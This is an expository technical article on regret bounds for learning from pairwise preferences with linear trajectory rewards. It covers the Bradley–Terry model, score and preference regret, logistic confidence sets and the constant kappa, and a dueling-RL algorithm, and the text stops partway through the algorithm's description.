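# Regret Bounds for Learning from Pairwise Preferences with Linear Rewards

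## The learning problem and what regret measures

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The agent tries two behaviours, a judge reports which went better, and the agent adjusts. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. People find it much easier to pick the better of two outcomes. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fine-tune a language model on people's choices between pairs of its answers.

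An agent that does not yet know what the judge values will choose poorly at first. Regret is the standard measure of how much this matters. It is the total reward the agent gives up while learning, relative to the best available way of acting. A regret bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on this total. Here, the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, and the agent knows how its environment responds to actions. Under these assumptions, the bound grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds of comparison.

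### One round of play

The set-up follows *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021). An episode lasts $H$ steps. At each step the learner sees a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The full record of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next action given what has happened so far in the episode. Running the same policy twice can produce different trajectories, since the environment, the policy, or both may be random. For a language model, the policy is the model, and a trajectory is a prompt together with its response.

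A feature map $\phi$ turns each trajectory into a vector of $d$ numbers. For a kitchen robot these might be the number of dishes washed, the minutes taken, and a 0 or 1 for whether anything broke. The linear reward assumption is that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its features,

$$s(\tau) = \langle \phi(\tau), w^* \rangle,$$

with a fixed weight vector $w^*$. The learner knows $\phi$ but not $w^*$, so it knows what might matter to the judge and has to find out how much. It also knows two upper limits: no feature vector is longer than $B$, and $w^*$ is no longer than $W$. Every score therefore lies between $-BW$ and $BW$, and two scores differ by at most $2BW$.

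The reward is linear in the features, but the features can be complicated functions of the whole episode. The breakage indicator, for example, is not a sum of contributions from separate steps, because a second broken plate adds nothing to it. A robot that has already broken a plate can't lose any more reward on that feature and might as well hurry, so the best policy may need to depend on what has already happened. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore compare the learner with all history-dependent policies.

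The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(s(\tau_1) - s(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ means that the judge prefers $\tau_1$. Equal scores give a fair coin flip. A score difference of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The model fixes the unit of the score: one point is one unit of log-odds. It does not fix the zero. As Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, comparisons can identify a reward only up to an additive constant. (This does no harm, because regret depends only on score differences as well.)

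Round $t$ then goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses two policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$, using everything it has seen in earlier rounds.
2. It runs each policy for one episode and obtains trajectories $\tau_t^1$ and $\tau_t^2$.
3. It receives one bit, $o_t$, which equals 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_t^1$ and 0 otherwise.

That single bit is all the learner observes about $w^*$ in the round. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the learner incurs regret on both trajectories but learns only from the difference between their features. Comparing two near-optimal trajectories with nearly identical features adds almost no regret but also provides almost no information.

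### What known dynamics buy

Write $\phi(\pi)$ for the average of $\phi(\tau)$ over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces:

$$\phi(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid \pi)\, \phi(\tau).$$

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability of choosing each action, and the environment's probability of moving to each next state. The learner chooses the policy, so if it also knows the starting distribution and the transition probabilities, it can compute $\phi(\pi)$ for a policy it has never run.

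The inner product is linear, so the expected score of a policy is $s(\pi) = \langle \phi(\pi), w^* \rangle$. This score depends on the policy only through the $d$-dimensional vector $\phi(\pi)$, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a vector from a known set. The best policy's vector extends furthest in the direction of $w^*$.

This is close to a linear bandit, a standard problem in which the learner repeatedly picks a vector $x$ from a known set and observes $\langle x, w^* \rangle$ plus noise. The reduction matters because there are too many policies to try one by one. With two states, two actions and three steps, there are 42 possible histories at which a policy must pick an action, and hence $2^{42}$ deterministic policies, more than four trillion. A method that learns $w^*$ only has to estimate $d$ numbers, however many policies there are, and the known-dynamics bound of Pacchiano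 and colleagues does not depend on the number of states or actions. When the learner must also estimate the dynamics, their bound has additional terms that grow with both.

When the dynamics are known, the learner does not have to estimate them from data. Searching the set of vectors $\phi(\pi)$ for the best point can still be very slow, and a regret bound does not account for running time.

The problem differs from an ordinary linear bandit in two ways. First, the learner gets one bit about a difference in reward instead of a noisy reading of the reward itself. Second, the learner picks the average features $\phi(\pi_t^1)$ and $\phi(\pi_t^2)$, but the judge compares two individual trajectories, whose features vary around those averages. This variation is easy to overlook and causes difficulties later.

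### Score regret

Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest expected score. Score regret is

$$R_T^{\text{scr}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ s(\pi^*) - \frac{s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)}{2} \right].$$

If the best policy has expected score 3 and the learner plays policies worth 2 and 2.6, the round adds 0.7 to the regret, the average of the gaps 1 and 0.4. The formula uses expected scores, so a lucky or unlucky episode doesn't change the regret. The same average over the pair is still in use, for example in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026).

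Other papers define regret differently, so anyone comparing published bounds has to check which definition each one uses. Novoseller and colleagues add the two gaps without halving, which doubles the regret. They also let $T$ count individual time steps, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues count rounds. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues define a "weak" regret that counts only the better of the two options, which suits settings where the user ends up with whichever option they prefer.

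A round adds zero score regret only if both policies played are optimal. At the start the learner does not know which policies are optimal, and playing one policy against itself may not reveal them. Deb and colleagues note that in a bandit without trajectories, such a self-duel is a fair coin flip and carries no information. Here two runs of one policy can produce different trajectories, and the judge's choice between them is evidence about $w^*$, but only about features that vary from run to run. A kitchen robot whose policy never breaks anything learns nothing from self-duels about how much the judge minds breakage. The learner therefore generally has to incur some regret in order to learn, and the question is how small that regret can be.

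Suppose a theorem guarantees $R_T^{\text{scr}} \le C\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss per round of at most $C/\sqrt{T}$, which falls to zero as $T$ grows. With $C = 10$, the total loss is at most 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. After a million rounds it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round. A learner that settled on a policy with a gap of 0.1 would have lost 100,000 by then. The theorem bounds only the total, so an occasional round late in the run can still have a large loss.

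No learner can lose more than $2BW$ per round, so $R_T^{\text{scr}} \le 2BW\,T$ holds for any learner. The theorem improves on this only once $T$ exceeds $(C/2BW)^2$. If $C$ is 2,000 and $BW$ is 1, it gives no improvement for the first million rounds.

### From regret to a number of comparisons

Often what one wants at the end is a single good policy, not a low running total. A regret bound delivers that too. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual argument for learners that run one policy per episode, and it carries over directly. Pick one of the $2T$ played policies uniformly at random. Its expected gap to the best policy is exactly the average loss per round, which is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$) then shows that the gap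 is at most $C/(\delta\sqrt{T})$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ it is enough to take

$$T = \frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The learner can avoid the extra comparisons that the $\delta^2$ requires by keeping all $2T$ policies instead of picking one. At the start of each episode, it draws one of them uniformly at random and follows it to the end. This mixture is a randomised policy whose expected score is the average of the scores played, so its gap equals $R_T^{\text{scr}}/T$ with no additional probability of failure. Whenever the regret bound holds, $T = C^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons suffice.

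If $C = d = 20$ and the tolerated gap is 0.1, the mixture needs 40,000 comparisons. Getting a single randomly chosen policy to meet that target nine times in ten takes four million. These counts are optimistic because real constants are larger. Each comparison uses two episodes. Because $C$ is proportional to $d$, the count grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the number of features or halving the tolerated gap quadruples it.

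### Preference regret

Scores are invisible, and one might prefer to measure loss in something closer to what the judge does. Preference regret makes the same comparison in probabilities:

$$R_T^{\text{pref}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\Pr(\pi^* \succ \pi_t^1) + \Pr(\pi^* \succ \pi_t^2) - 1}{2}, \qquad \Pr(\pi \succ \pi') := \sigma\big(s(\pi) - s(\pi')\big).$$

A policy whose expected score falls short of the best by $g$ contributes $\sigma(g) - \tfrac12$, the amount by which the optimal policy's winning probability exceeds an even chance (half of it, strictly, since the formula averages over the pair). Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the policy with the highest expected score is also the one that wins most often by this formula, so the two regrets share the same $\pi^*$. How far they agree in size depends on the gap:

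| Score gap $g$ | Preference loss $\sigma(g)-\tfrac12$ | Preference loss divided by $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.49995 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.025 |

For small gaps the ratio is almost constant. The slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds $1/4$, so preference regret is at most a quarter of score regret, whatever $B$ and $W$ are. In the other direction, $\sigma$ bends downwards for positive arguments, so the ratio is smallest at the largest gap the assumptions allow. With $B$ and $W$ at most 1, that gap is 2, and

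$$0.19\,R_T^{\text{scr}} \le R_T^{\text{pref}} \le 0.25\,R_T^{\text{scr}}.$$

Pacchiano and colleagues state a looser version, with constants $1/(2(e+1)) \approx 0.134$ and $1/2$. Their proof covers only gaps between 0 and 1, although $B = W = 1$ permits gaps up to 2. The claim still holds, because the lower constant 0.134 remains valid for gaps up to about 3.5.

Past that point, preference regret per round levels off near one half, while score regret keeps growing with the gap. A learner that loses 10 points in every round has practically the same preference regret as one that loses 20, but half the score regret. Since gaps never exceed $2BW$, multiplying a preference bound by $2BW/(\sigma(2BW) - \tfrac12)$ gives a score bound. This factor is close to $4BW$ when $BW$ is large, so the conversion keeps the $\sqrt{T}$ rate but worsens the constant. A bound on score regret is the stronger of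 the two, since it implies a preference bound without increasing the constant.

### Why σ of the expected scores is not a win rate

The Bradley–Terry model describes preferences between trajectories. To define preference regret, Pacchiano and colleagues "lift" it to policies by putting expected scores into $\sigma$. This step is questionable because the result is in general not the rate at which one policy's trajectories beat the other's.

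Suppose policy A scores $+10$ with probability 0.2 and $-1$ otherwise, while policy B always scores 0. This fits the linear model with two features, one marking success and one marking failure, and $w^* = (10, -1)$. Then $\phi(A) = (0.2, 0.8)$, $\phi(B) = (0, 0)$, and A's expected score is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 = 1.2$. A is the better policy. The lifted formula gives it a winning probability of $\sigma(1.2) \approx 76.9\%$. The rate at which A's trajectories win is

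$$0.2\,\sigma(10) + 0.8\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.2 \times 1.000 + 0.8 \times 0.269 \approx 41.5\%.$$

So A is better but loses most of its comparisons. The judge is barely more likely to prefer A when it leads by 10 points than when it leads by 5, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat in that range, so A's rare large wins don't make up for its frequent small losses. The average of $\sigma$ over random scores generally differs from $\sigma$ of the average score.

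The mistake matters most in estimation. A learner that treated each bit as a draw with probability $\sigma(s(A) - s(B))$ would see A win 41.5% of the time and infer a score difference of $\ln(0.415/0.585) \approx -0.34$. It would rank B above A, with growing confidence as it collected more data. The remedy is to estimate $w^*$ from the features of the trajectories that the judge compared, $\phi(\tau_t^1) - \phi(\tau_t^2)$, and to use the averages $\phi(\pi)$ for choosing policies. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm does this, so their bound on score regret does not depend on the lifted formula. Their comparison of the two regrets does depend on it, and holds for preference regret as they define it. With the true win rate in place of the formula, a learner that played B in every round of this example would have negative preference regret while losing 1.2 points a round.

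Let $X$ be the random score difference between the two trajectories. A second-order Taylor expansion bounds the distance between the true win rate and the lifted formula by about 0.048 times the variance of $X$. In the example, the variance is 19.4, so the bound is too loose to be useful. When $B$ and $W$ are at most 1, the variance is at most 2 and the two numbers differ by less than 0.1, which is small but can still reverse the order of two policies that are close to each other. Shi and colleagues avoid the issue by defining the preference probability on the sampled trajectories themselves. Their variant of the problem has unknown dynamics and compares each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy.

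### Where the problem came from

The lifted formula comes from an older problem in which it is exactly right. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted to use clicks to improve a search engine. Clicks are a poor measure of the absolute quality of a page of results, but when the results of two ranking methods are interleaved, clicks reliably show which method the user prefers. Their learner repeatedly picks two points in a $d$-dimensional space of ranking methods and sees which one wins. Each point has a fixed utility, there are no trajectories, and the winning probability is $\sigma$ of the utility difference. They measured regret in preference probabilities and proved a bound that grows as $T^{3/4}$. By the conversion above, this rate means that the number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with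 $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a rate of $\sqrt{T}$. For a finite list of $K$ options, Yue and colleagues obtained regret of order $K\log T$ divided by the margin by which the best option beats the runner-up. This grows far more slowly with $T$, but the guarantee weakens as the top two options get closer.

Novoseller and colleagues introduced regret guarantees to reinforcement learning from preferences. Their method, dueling posterior sampling, keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics and rewards. In each round it draws two samples from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, and runs both policies for comparison. They proved a regret rate of $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The result averages over the learner's prior beliefs and assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of score differences, whereas Bradley–Terry uses the S-shaped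 $\sigma$. It is also asymptotic, so it describes how regret grows in the long run but doesn't bound it at any particular $T$. They attributed the lack of a finite-time bound to the unknown dynamics. Their intermediate bounds, which cover the regret of one policy when the other comes from a fixed distribution, would hold at finite times if the learner knew the dynamics in advance.

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) separates work on regret bounds from Xu and colleagues' 2020 bound on the number of steps and comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy. The separation is sensible because a method that finds a good policy may have behaved arbitrarily badly during the search, even though low regret does yield a good policy.

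Pacchiano and colleagues then gave what they describe as the first finite-time regret analysis for linear rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. When the dynamics are known, their bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $B$, $W$ and the flatness of $\sigma$. The conference version, published two years later, lists the names in a different order and is cited as Saha, Pacchiano and Lee (2023), but the result is the same.

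## Estimating the reward from comparisons

At the start of each round, the learner must estimate $w^*$ from the bits it has collected and bound the estimate's error. The usual method is logistic regression on feature differences, which replaces least squares. Least squares would work if the judge gave numerical scores, but as *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) points out, it does not carry over to preferences, because the learner never sees a reward.

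### The likelihood

Write $x_\ell = \phi(\tau_\ell^1) - \phi(\tau_\ell^2)$ for the difference between the features of the two trajectories in round $\ell$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers the first with probability $\sigma(\langle x_\ell, w^*\rangle)$. Before round $t$ the learner has $t-1$ comparisons, and its estimate $\hat w_t$ is the vector that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_t(w) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} \Big[ o_\ell \log \sigma(\langle x_\ell, w\rangle) + (1-o_\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(\langle x_\ell, w\rangle)\big) \Big] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

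In each comparison only one of the two logarithms counts: the log-probability that $w$ gives to the choice the judge made. The last term penalises long vectors, with a strength $\lambda > 0$ that the learner sets. It makes the function strictly concave, so there is exactly one maximum. (Pacchiano and colleagues print the penalty inside the sum, which would multiply it by $t-1$. This must be a misprint, since their later formulas count it once, and so do Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, the source of the method.)

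Setting the gradient to zero gives the first-order condition

$$g_t(\hat w_t) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} o_\ell\, x_\ell, \qquad g_t(w) := \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} \sigma(\langle x_\ell, w\rangle)\, x_\ell + \lambda w.$$

If the judge compared the same two trajectories every time, this condition would make the fitted win rate equal the observed one, apart from a small correction for the penalty. The condition has no closed-form solution, so the learner has to solve it numerically.

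### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose there is a single feature, and the judge compares the same two trajectories $n$ times. Their score gap is $g$, so the better one wins with probability $p = \sigma(g)$. The learner observes the fraction of wins and inverts $\sigma$ to estimate the gap. A small error in the win rate becomes an error in the gap $1/\sigma'(g)$ times as large. At a gap of 0, overestimating the win rate by half a percentage point shifts the inferred gap by 0.02. At a gap of 5, where the true win rate is 99.33%, the same overestimate gives an inferred gap of 6.4.

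There is a partial compensation. The win fraction has standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is small when the outcome is lopsided, and for the logistic function $p(1-p)$ happens to equal $\sigma'(g)$. Dividing by the slope gives the standard error of the estimated gap:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma'(g)/n}}{\sigma'(g)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(g)}}.$$

The number of comparisons needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to $1/\sigma'(g)$.

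| Score gap | Win rate of the better trajectory | Slope $\sigma'$ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Relative to gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 950 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.0066 | 15,000 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million | 5,500 |

In each of the last two rows, the judge picks the worse trajectory about 100 times. When the gap is large, almost all the information comes from these choices, so the learner has to wait for them to occur.

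A lopsided comparison can be more informative about $w^*$ than a near-tie, because the information also depends on how much the trajectories' features differ. Two trajectories with identical features tie whatever the weight is, so comparing them gives no information about it. If the feature difference is $x$, one comparison carries information $x^2\sigma'(xw^*)$ about the weight. With $w^* = 1$, this peaks at $x \approx 2.4$, where the better trajectory wins about 92% of the time. Beyond that point, the information falls because $\sigma'$ shrinks faster than $x^2$ grows.

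### Where κ comes from

The confidence set needs a single number that covers the flattest part of $\sigma$ the learner might have to work with. This number, $\kappa$, is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(\langle x, w\rangle)$ over all feature differences $x$ between two trajectories and all vectors $w$ no longer than $W$. Feature differences can be as long as $2B$, and score differences as large as $2BW$. Since $1/\sigma'(z) = 2 + e^z + e^{-z}$,

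$$\kappa \le 2 + e^{2BW} + e^{-2BW}.$$

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, define $\kappa$ this way. Pacchiano and colleagues take the maximum over vectors of length $B$, but the vectors in their likelihood are differences, which can have length $2B$. This mistake halves the exponent. Their definition gives 5.1 when $BW = 1$ and 150 when $BW = 5$, but the correct values are 9.5 and about 22,000.

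The formula gives a worst-case value, and known structure in the features can lower it. For example, if no feature is negative, two feature vectors differ by at most $\sqrt2 B$, and $\kappa$ at $BW = 5$ falls from 22,000 to about 1,200. Li and colleagues computed $\kappa$ while training a reward model on features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and got about 172, with a spread of 85. By the formula, a $\kappa$ of 172 corresponds to a largest score difference of about 5.1, or a preference probability of 99.4%.

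More generally, if the better trajectory wins a comparison with probability $p$, then $\kappa$ is at least $1/(p(1-p))$. Faury and colleagues make the same point about predicting clicks on web pages, where a click rate of one in a thousand implies a $\kappa$ of about 1,000.

### The confidence set

With several features, the learner's accuracy depends on the direction. The data matrix keeps track of this:

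$$V_t = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} x_\ell x_\ell^\top.$$

For a vector $v$, let $\|v\|_{V_t} = \sqrt{v^\top V_t v}$. This length is large if the options in past comparisons often differed along $v$, so a bound on $\|w - w^*\|_{V_t}$ limits the error more tightly in such directions than in others.

One obstacle remains. The slope bound $1/\kappa$ holds only for vectors of length at most $W$, and nothing in the likelihood stops $\hat w_t$ from being longer. The learner therefore replaces it with

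$$w_t^L = \arg\min_{\|w\|\le W} \big\| g_t(w) - g_t(\hat w_t) \big\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

This is the allowed vector whose predictions, summed up by $g_t$, are closest to those of $\hat w_t$. Simply shortening $\hat w_t$ would not do, because the proof measures distance through $g_t$. The minimisation is not convex and can be hard to carry out. Faury and colleagues observe that it is unnecessary whenever $\hat w_t$ is already short enough, which they say is the most frequent case in practice. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) avoids the extra step by imposing the length limit during the fit itself. (Its $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the slope, the inverse of the $\kappa$ here, so formulas from the two conventions don't mix.)

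The confidence set is

$$C_t(\delta) = \big\{ w : \|w - w_t^L\|_{V_t} \le 2\kappa\,\beta_t(\delta) \big\},$$

$$\beta_t(\delta) = \sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \sqrt{\log\frac1\delta + 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{4B^2t}{\kappa\lambda d}\Big)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the confidence set contains $w^*$ in every round. Faury and colleagues proved this for vectors of length at most 1. Pacchiano and colleagues adapted this result, but their formula has $tB$ where the one here has $4B^2t$. The factor here is $4B^2$ because the squared length of a difference between two vectors can be that large. Li and colleagues use the same factor. The proof has four steps.

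1. By the mean value theorem, $g_t(w^*) - g_t(w_t^L) = G_t(w^* - w_t^L)$. Here $G_t$ is $\lambda I$ plus the sum of the $x_\ell x_\ell^\top$, each weighted by an average slope of $\sigma$. Both vectors have length at most $W$, so every weight is at least $1/\kappa$, and $G_t$ is at least $V_t/\kappa$ in every direction. It follows that $\|w^* - w_t^L\|_{V_t} \le \kappa\,\|g_t(w^*) - g_t(w_t^L)\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. This is the division by the slope from the one-feature example, and it is where $\kappa$ enters.
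2. The vector $w^*$ is itself a candidate in the projection, so $g_t(w_t^L)$ is at least as close to $g_t(\hat w_t)$ as $g_t(w^*)$ is. The triangle inequality then bounds the right-hand side by $2\kappa\,\|g_t(\hat w_t) - g_t(w^*)\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. The factor 2 is the price of projecting.
3. By the first-order condition, $g_t(\hat w_t) - g_t(w^*) = \sum_\ell \varepsilon_\ell x_\ell - \lambda w^*$, where $\varepsilon_\ell = o_\ell - \sigma(\langle x_\ell, w^*\rangle)$ is the random part of the judge's choice.
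4. The term $\lambda w^*$ contributes at most $\sqrt\lambda\,W$. A concentration inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) bounds the noise term by the square root in $\beta_t$, for all rounds at once.

The fourth step requires $\varepsilon_\ell$ to have mean zero given everything that happened before the judge chose, including the two trajectories. So the learner may use earlier answers to choose the next comparison, but $x_\ell$ must contain the features of the actual trajectories, not policy averages.

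The first term of $\beta_t$ accounts for the bias from regularisation, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The $\log(1/\delta)$ accounts for the failure probability, and the term with $d$ accounts for noise in $d$ directions at once. A later section takes up the logarithm. With $B = W = \lambda = 1$, $d = 20$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the regularisation term is 1. Under the square root, the failure probability contributes 3 and the directions contribute 214, so $\beta_t$ is about 15.7 and depends much more on the number of features than on the confidence level. Lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million only raises $\beta_t$ to 16.1.

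The full radius, $2\kappa\beta_t$, is about 300. If every feature difference has the maximum length of 2 and the comparisons cover the 20 directions evenly, $V_t$ is about 2,000 in each direction, and the set extends $300/\sqrt{2{,}000} \approx 6.7$ on either side of the estimate. The learner knew from the start that $w^*$ has length at most 1, so after 10,000 comparisons the set provides no new information. The half-width only falls below 1 after about 780,000 comparisons. Part of this width comes from loose constants. The noise in one bit spans an interval of length 1, and for such noise the same inequality allows $\tfrac12\log(1/\delta)$ and $\tfrac d4\log(\cdot)$ under the root, which would reduce $\beta_t$ from 15.7 to about 6.3.

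The factor $\kappa$ is also larger than necessary. In the one-feature example, a gap of 5 required 38 times as many comparisons as a gap of 0. But the width of the confidence set is proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt n$, so under this bound, raising the largest allowed gap from 0 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $38^2$, or about 1,400. The bound is this loose because the proof combines the flattest slope with the largest noise, which never occur in the same comparison.

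Faury and colleagues' main contribution is a set that avoids this. They weight each $x_\ell x_\ell^\top$ by the slope $\sigma'(\langle x_\ell, w\rangle)$ at the candidate $w$, and prove a concentration inequality that accounts for the actual variance of the noise. This replaces the exponential factor in the radius with one that grows linearly with the largest score difference. Converting back to the unweighted matrix $V_t$ introduces a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, as in the one-feature example. The section on boundedness discusses how much of this carries over to regret.

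*Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) gives logistic confidence ellipsoids that scale with true or estimated variances and hold from the first round, without an initial phase of exploring every direction. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) derives the width of the confidence set from the existence of a low-regret online prediction algorithm, so proving a lower regret bound for prediction gives a smaller set.

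### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every score. If one feature equals 1 for every trajectory, its entry in every $x_\ell$ is zero, so its weight affects only the penalty, which sets the estimated weight to zero whatever the true value is. The data matrix never grows in this feature's direction, and the confidence set never narrows there, but regret does not depend on this weight.

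With language models, the judge usually compares two responses to the same prompt, so any feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels. The fitted scores can therefore be off by a different constant for each prompt. They can still rank responses to the same prompt, but a response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 2 on another.

A constraint on $w$ can remove a direction that comparisons cannot detect, but the constraint must match that direction. Li and colleagues assume, without explaining why, that the entries of $w^*$ sum to zero. This loses no generality if the features of every response add up to the same number, as they do when each feature marks one of several exclusive categories. Otherwise it rules out ordinary rewards. For example, if the two features are clean dishes and quick work, a judge who likes both has two positive weights, which cannot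 sum to zero.

The other failure occurs when the comparisons are separable, meaning that some vector $w$ gives the winner the higher score in every one. Doubling that $w$ doubles every margin and makes every observed choice more probable, so without a penalty the likelihood has no maximum and the estimate grows without bound. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. There, the log-likelihood of an observed preference keeps rising as its fitted probability approaches one. To fix this, the paper allows for a small probability of the opposite outcome, which makes a finite margin optimal.

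Separable data are common. If there are no more comparisons than features and the differences $x_\ell$ are linearly independent, the data are separable whatever the judge answers. Li and colleagues' reward model has 4,096 features, so its first few thousand comparisons may well be separable. Even with one feature and a true gap of 5, the better trajectory wins all of the first 100 comparisons about half the time.

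When no finite estimate minimises the loss, the signs are perfect accuracy on the training comparisons, a loss that slowly approaches zero, and an estimate that keeps getting longer until the optimiser stops. Regularisation makes the estimate finite, but $\lambda$ then determines its length. After 100 wins in 100 comparisons with $x = 1$, the estimated gap is 3.4 for $\lambda = 1$, 7.2 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 11.4 for $\lambda = 0.0001$, although the data show only that the gap is large. With $W = 5$, the projection would reduce the last two estimates to 5.

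### Updating without refitting

Unlike least squares, which can summarise past data in one matrix and one vector, the logistic likelihood requires the learner to store every comparison and process all of them at each step of each fit. Over 10,000 rounds, even one step per round means processing about 50 million comparisons. Li and colleagues give the total time for refitting in every round as order $T^2\log T$.

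Two papers from 2025 analyse estimators that use each comparison once and then discard it. Both build on earlier one-pass methods for logistic bandits. Li and colleagues treat preferences directly, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, cover a wider family of link functions. The update is essentially the same in both:

$$w'_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\widetilde H_t^{-1}\big(o_t - \sigma(\langle x_t, w_t\rangle)\big)\,x_t.$$

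Here $\eta$ is a step size. The bracket measures how far the current estimate's prediction was from the judge's choice. If the estimate gave the winner a probability of 99%, it barely changes. The matrix $\widetilde H_t$ summarises past comparisons, weighted by their slopes, so the estimate moves less in directions where the learner already has a lot of data. If $w'_{t+1}$ is longer than $W$, the learner replaces it with the nearest allowed vector, measuring distance with $\widetilde H_t$. This projection is convex, unlike the earlier one.

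Time and memory per round no longer depend on $t$, but they do depend on $d$. Zhang and colleagues report that each update takes time of order $d^3$, and the matrix has $d^2$ entries, almost 17 million for 4,096 features.

On 6,400 actively chosen comparisons, Li and colleagues' method took 1,489 seconds, compared with 4,982 for repeated refitting, and the reward model's accuracy was 70.4% instead of 69.8%. However, their code approximates the update with three steps of an iterative solver, without ever building the matrix, and skips the projection. The experiment therefore supports the idea more than the exact algorithm in the theorem.

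Both papers prove confidence sets with no factor of $\kappa$ in the radius, using slope-weighted matrices like the one in Faury and colleagues' refined set, but the constants can still be large. When the example with 20 features and 10,000 comparisons is rescaled to fit Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, their radius is about 125, mostly because their theorem requires a $\lambda$ of 840. Converting this radius to the unweighted matrix gives about 390, compared with 300 for the refitted estimate. Because $\kappa$ is only 9.5 in this example, removing it from the radius doesn't make up for the heavier regularisation.

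## Choosing which policies to compare and proving the bound

After each comparison, the learner uses its estimate $w_t^L$ and the confidence set around it to pick the next two policies to run. The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues discards every policy that another policy beats by more than the margin of error. It then runs the two remaining policies whose expected features differ most in directions that past comparisons have not covered.

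### The algorithm

Let $\bar x_t = \phi(\pi_t^1) - \phi(\pi_t^2)$ be the difference between the average features of the two policies in round $t$. This is the expected value of $x_t$, the difference between the two trajectories that the judge compares. Because the learner knows the dynamics, it can compute $\bar x_t$ before running anything. It keeps a second data matrix for these averages,

$$\bar V_t = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} \bar x_\ell \bar x_\ell^\top,$$

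alongside the matrix $V_t$, which sums over the trajectory differences $x_\ell$. The uncertainty norm of a vector $v$ is $\|v\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \bar V_t^{-1} v}$. It is large if past pairs of policies rarely differed along $v$.

In round $t$ the learner does the following:

1. It computes $w_t^L$ from the past comparisons.
2. It forms the set of policies that could still be optimal,
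$$\Pi_t = \Big\{ \pi : \langle \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi'), w_t^L\rangle + \gamma_t \|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } \pi' \Big\}.$$
3. It picks the pair in $\Pi_t$ with the largest $\|\phi(\pi^1)-\phi(\pi^2)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$.
4. It runs both policies, records the judge's choice and updates both matrices.

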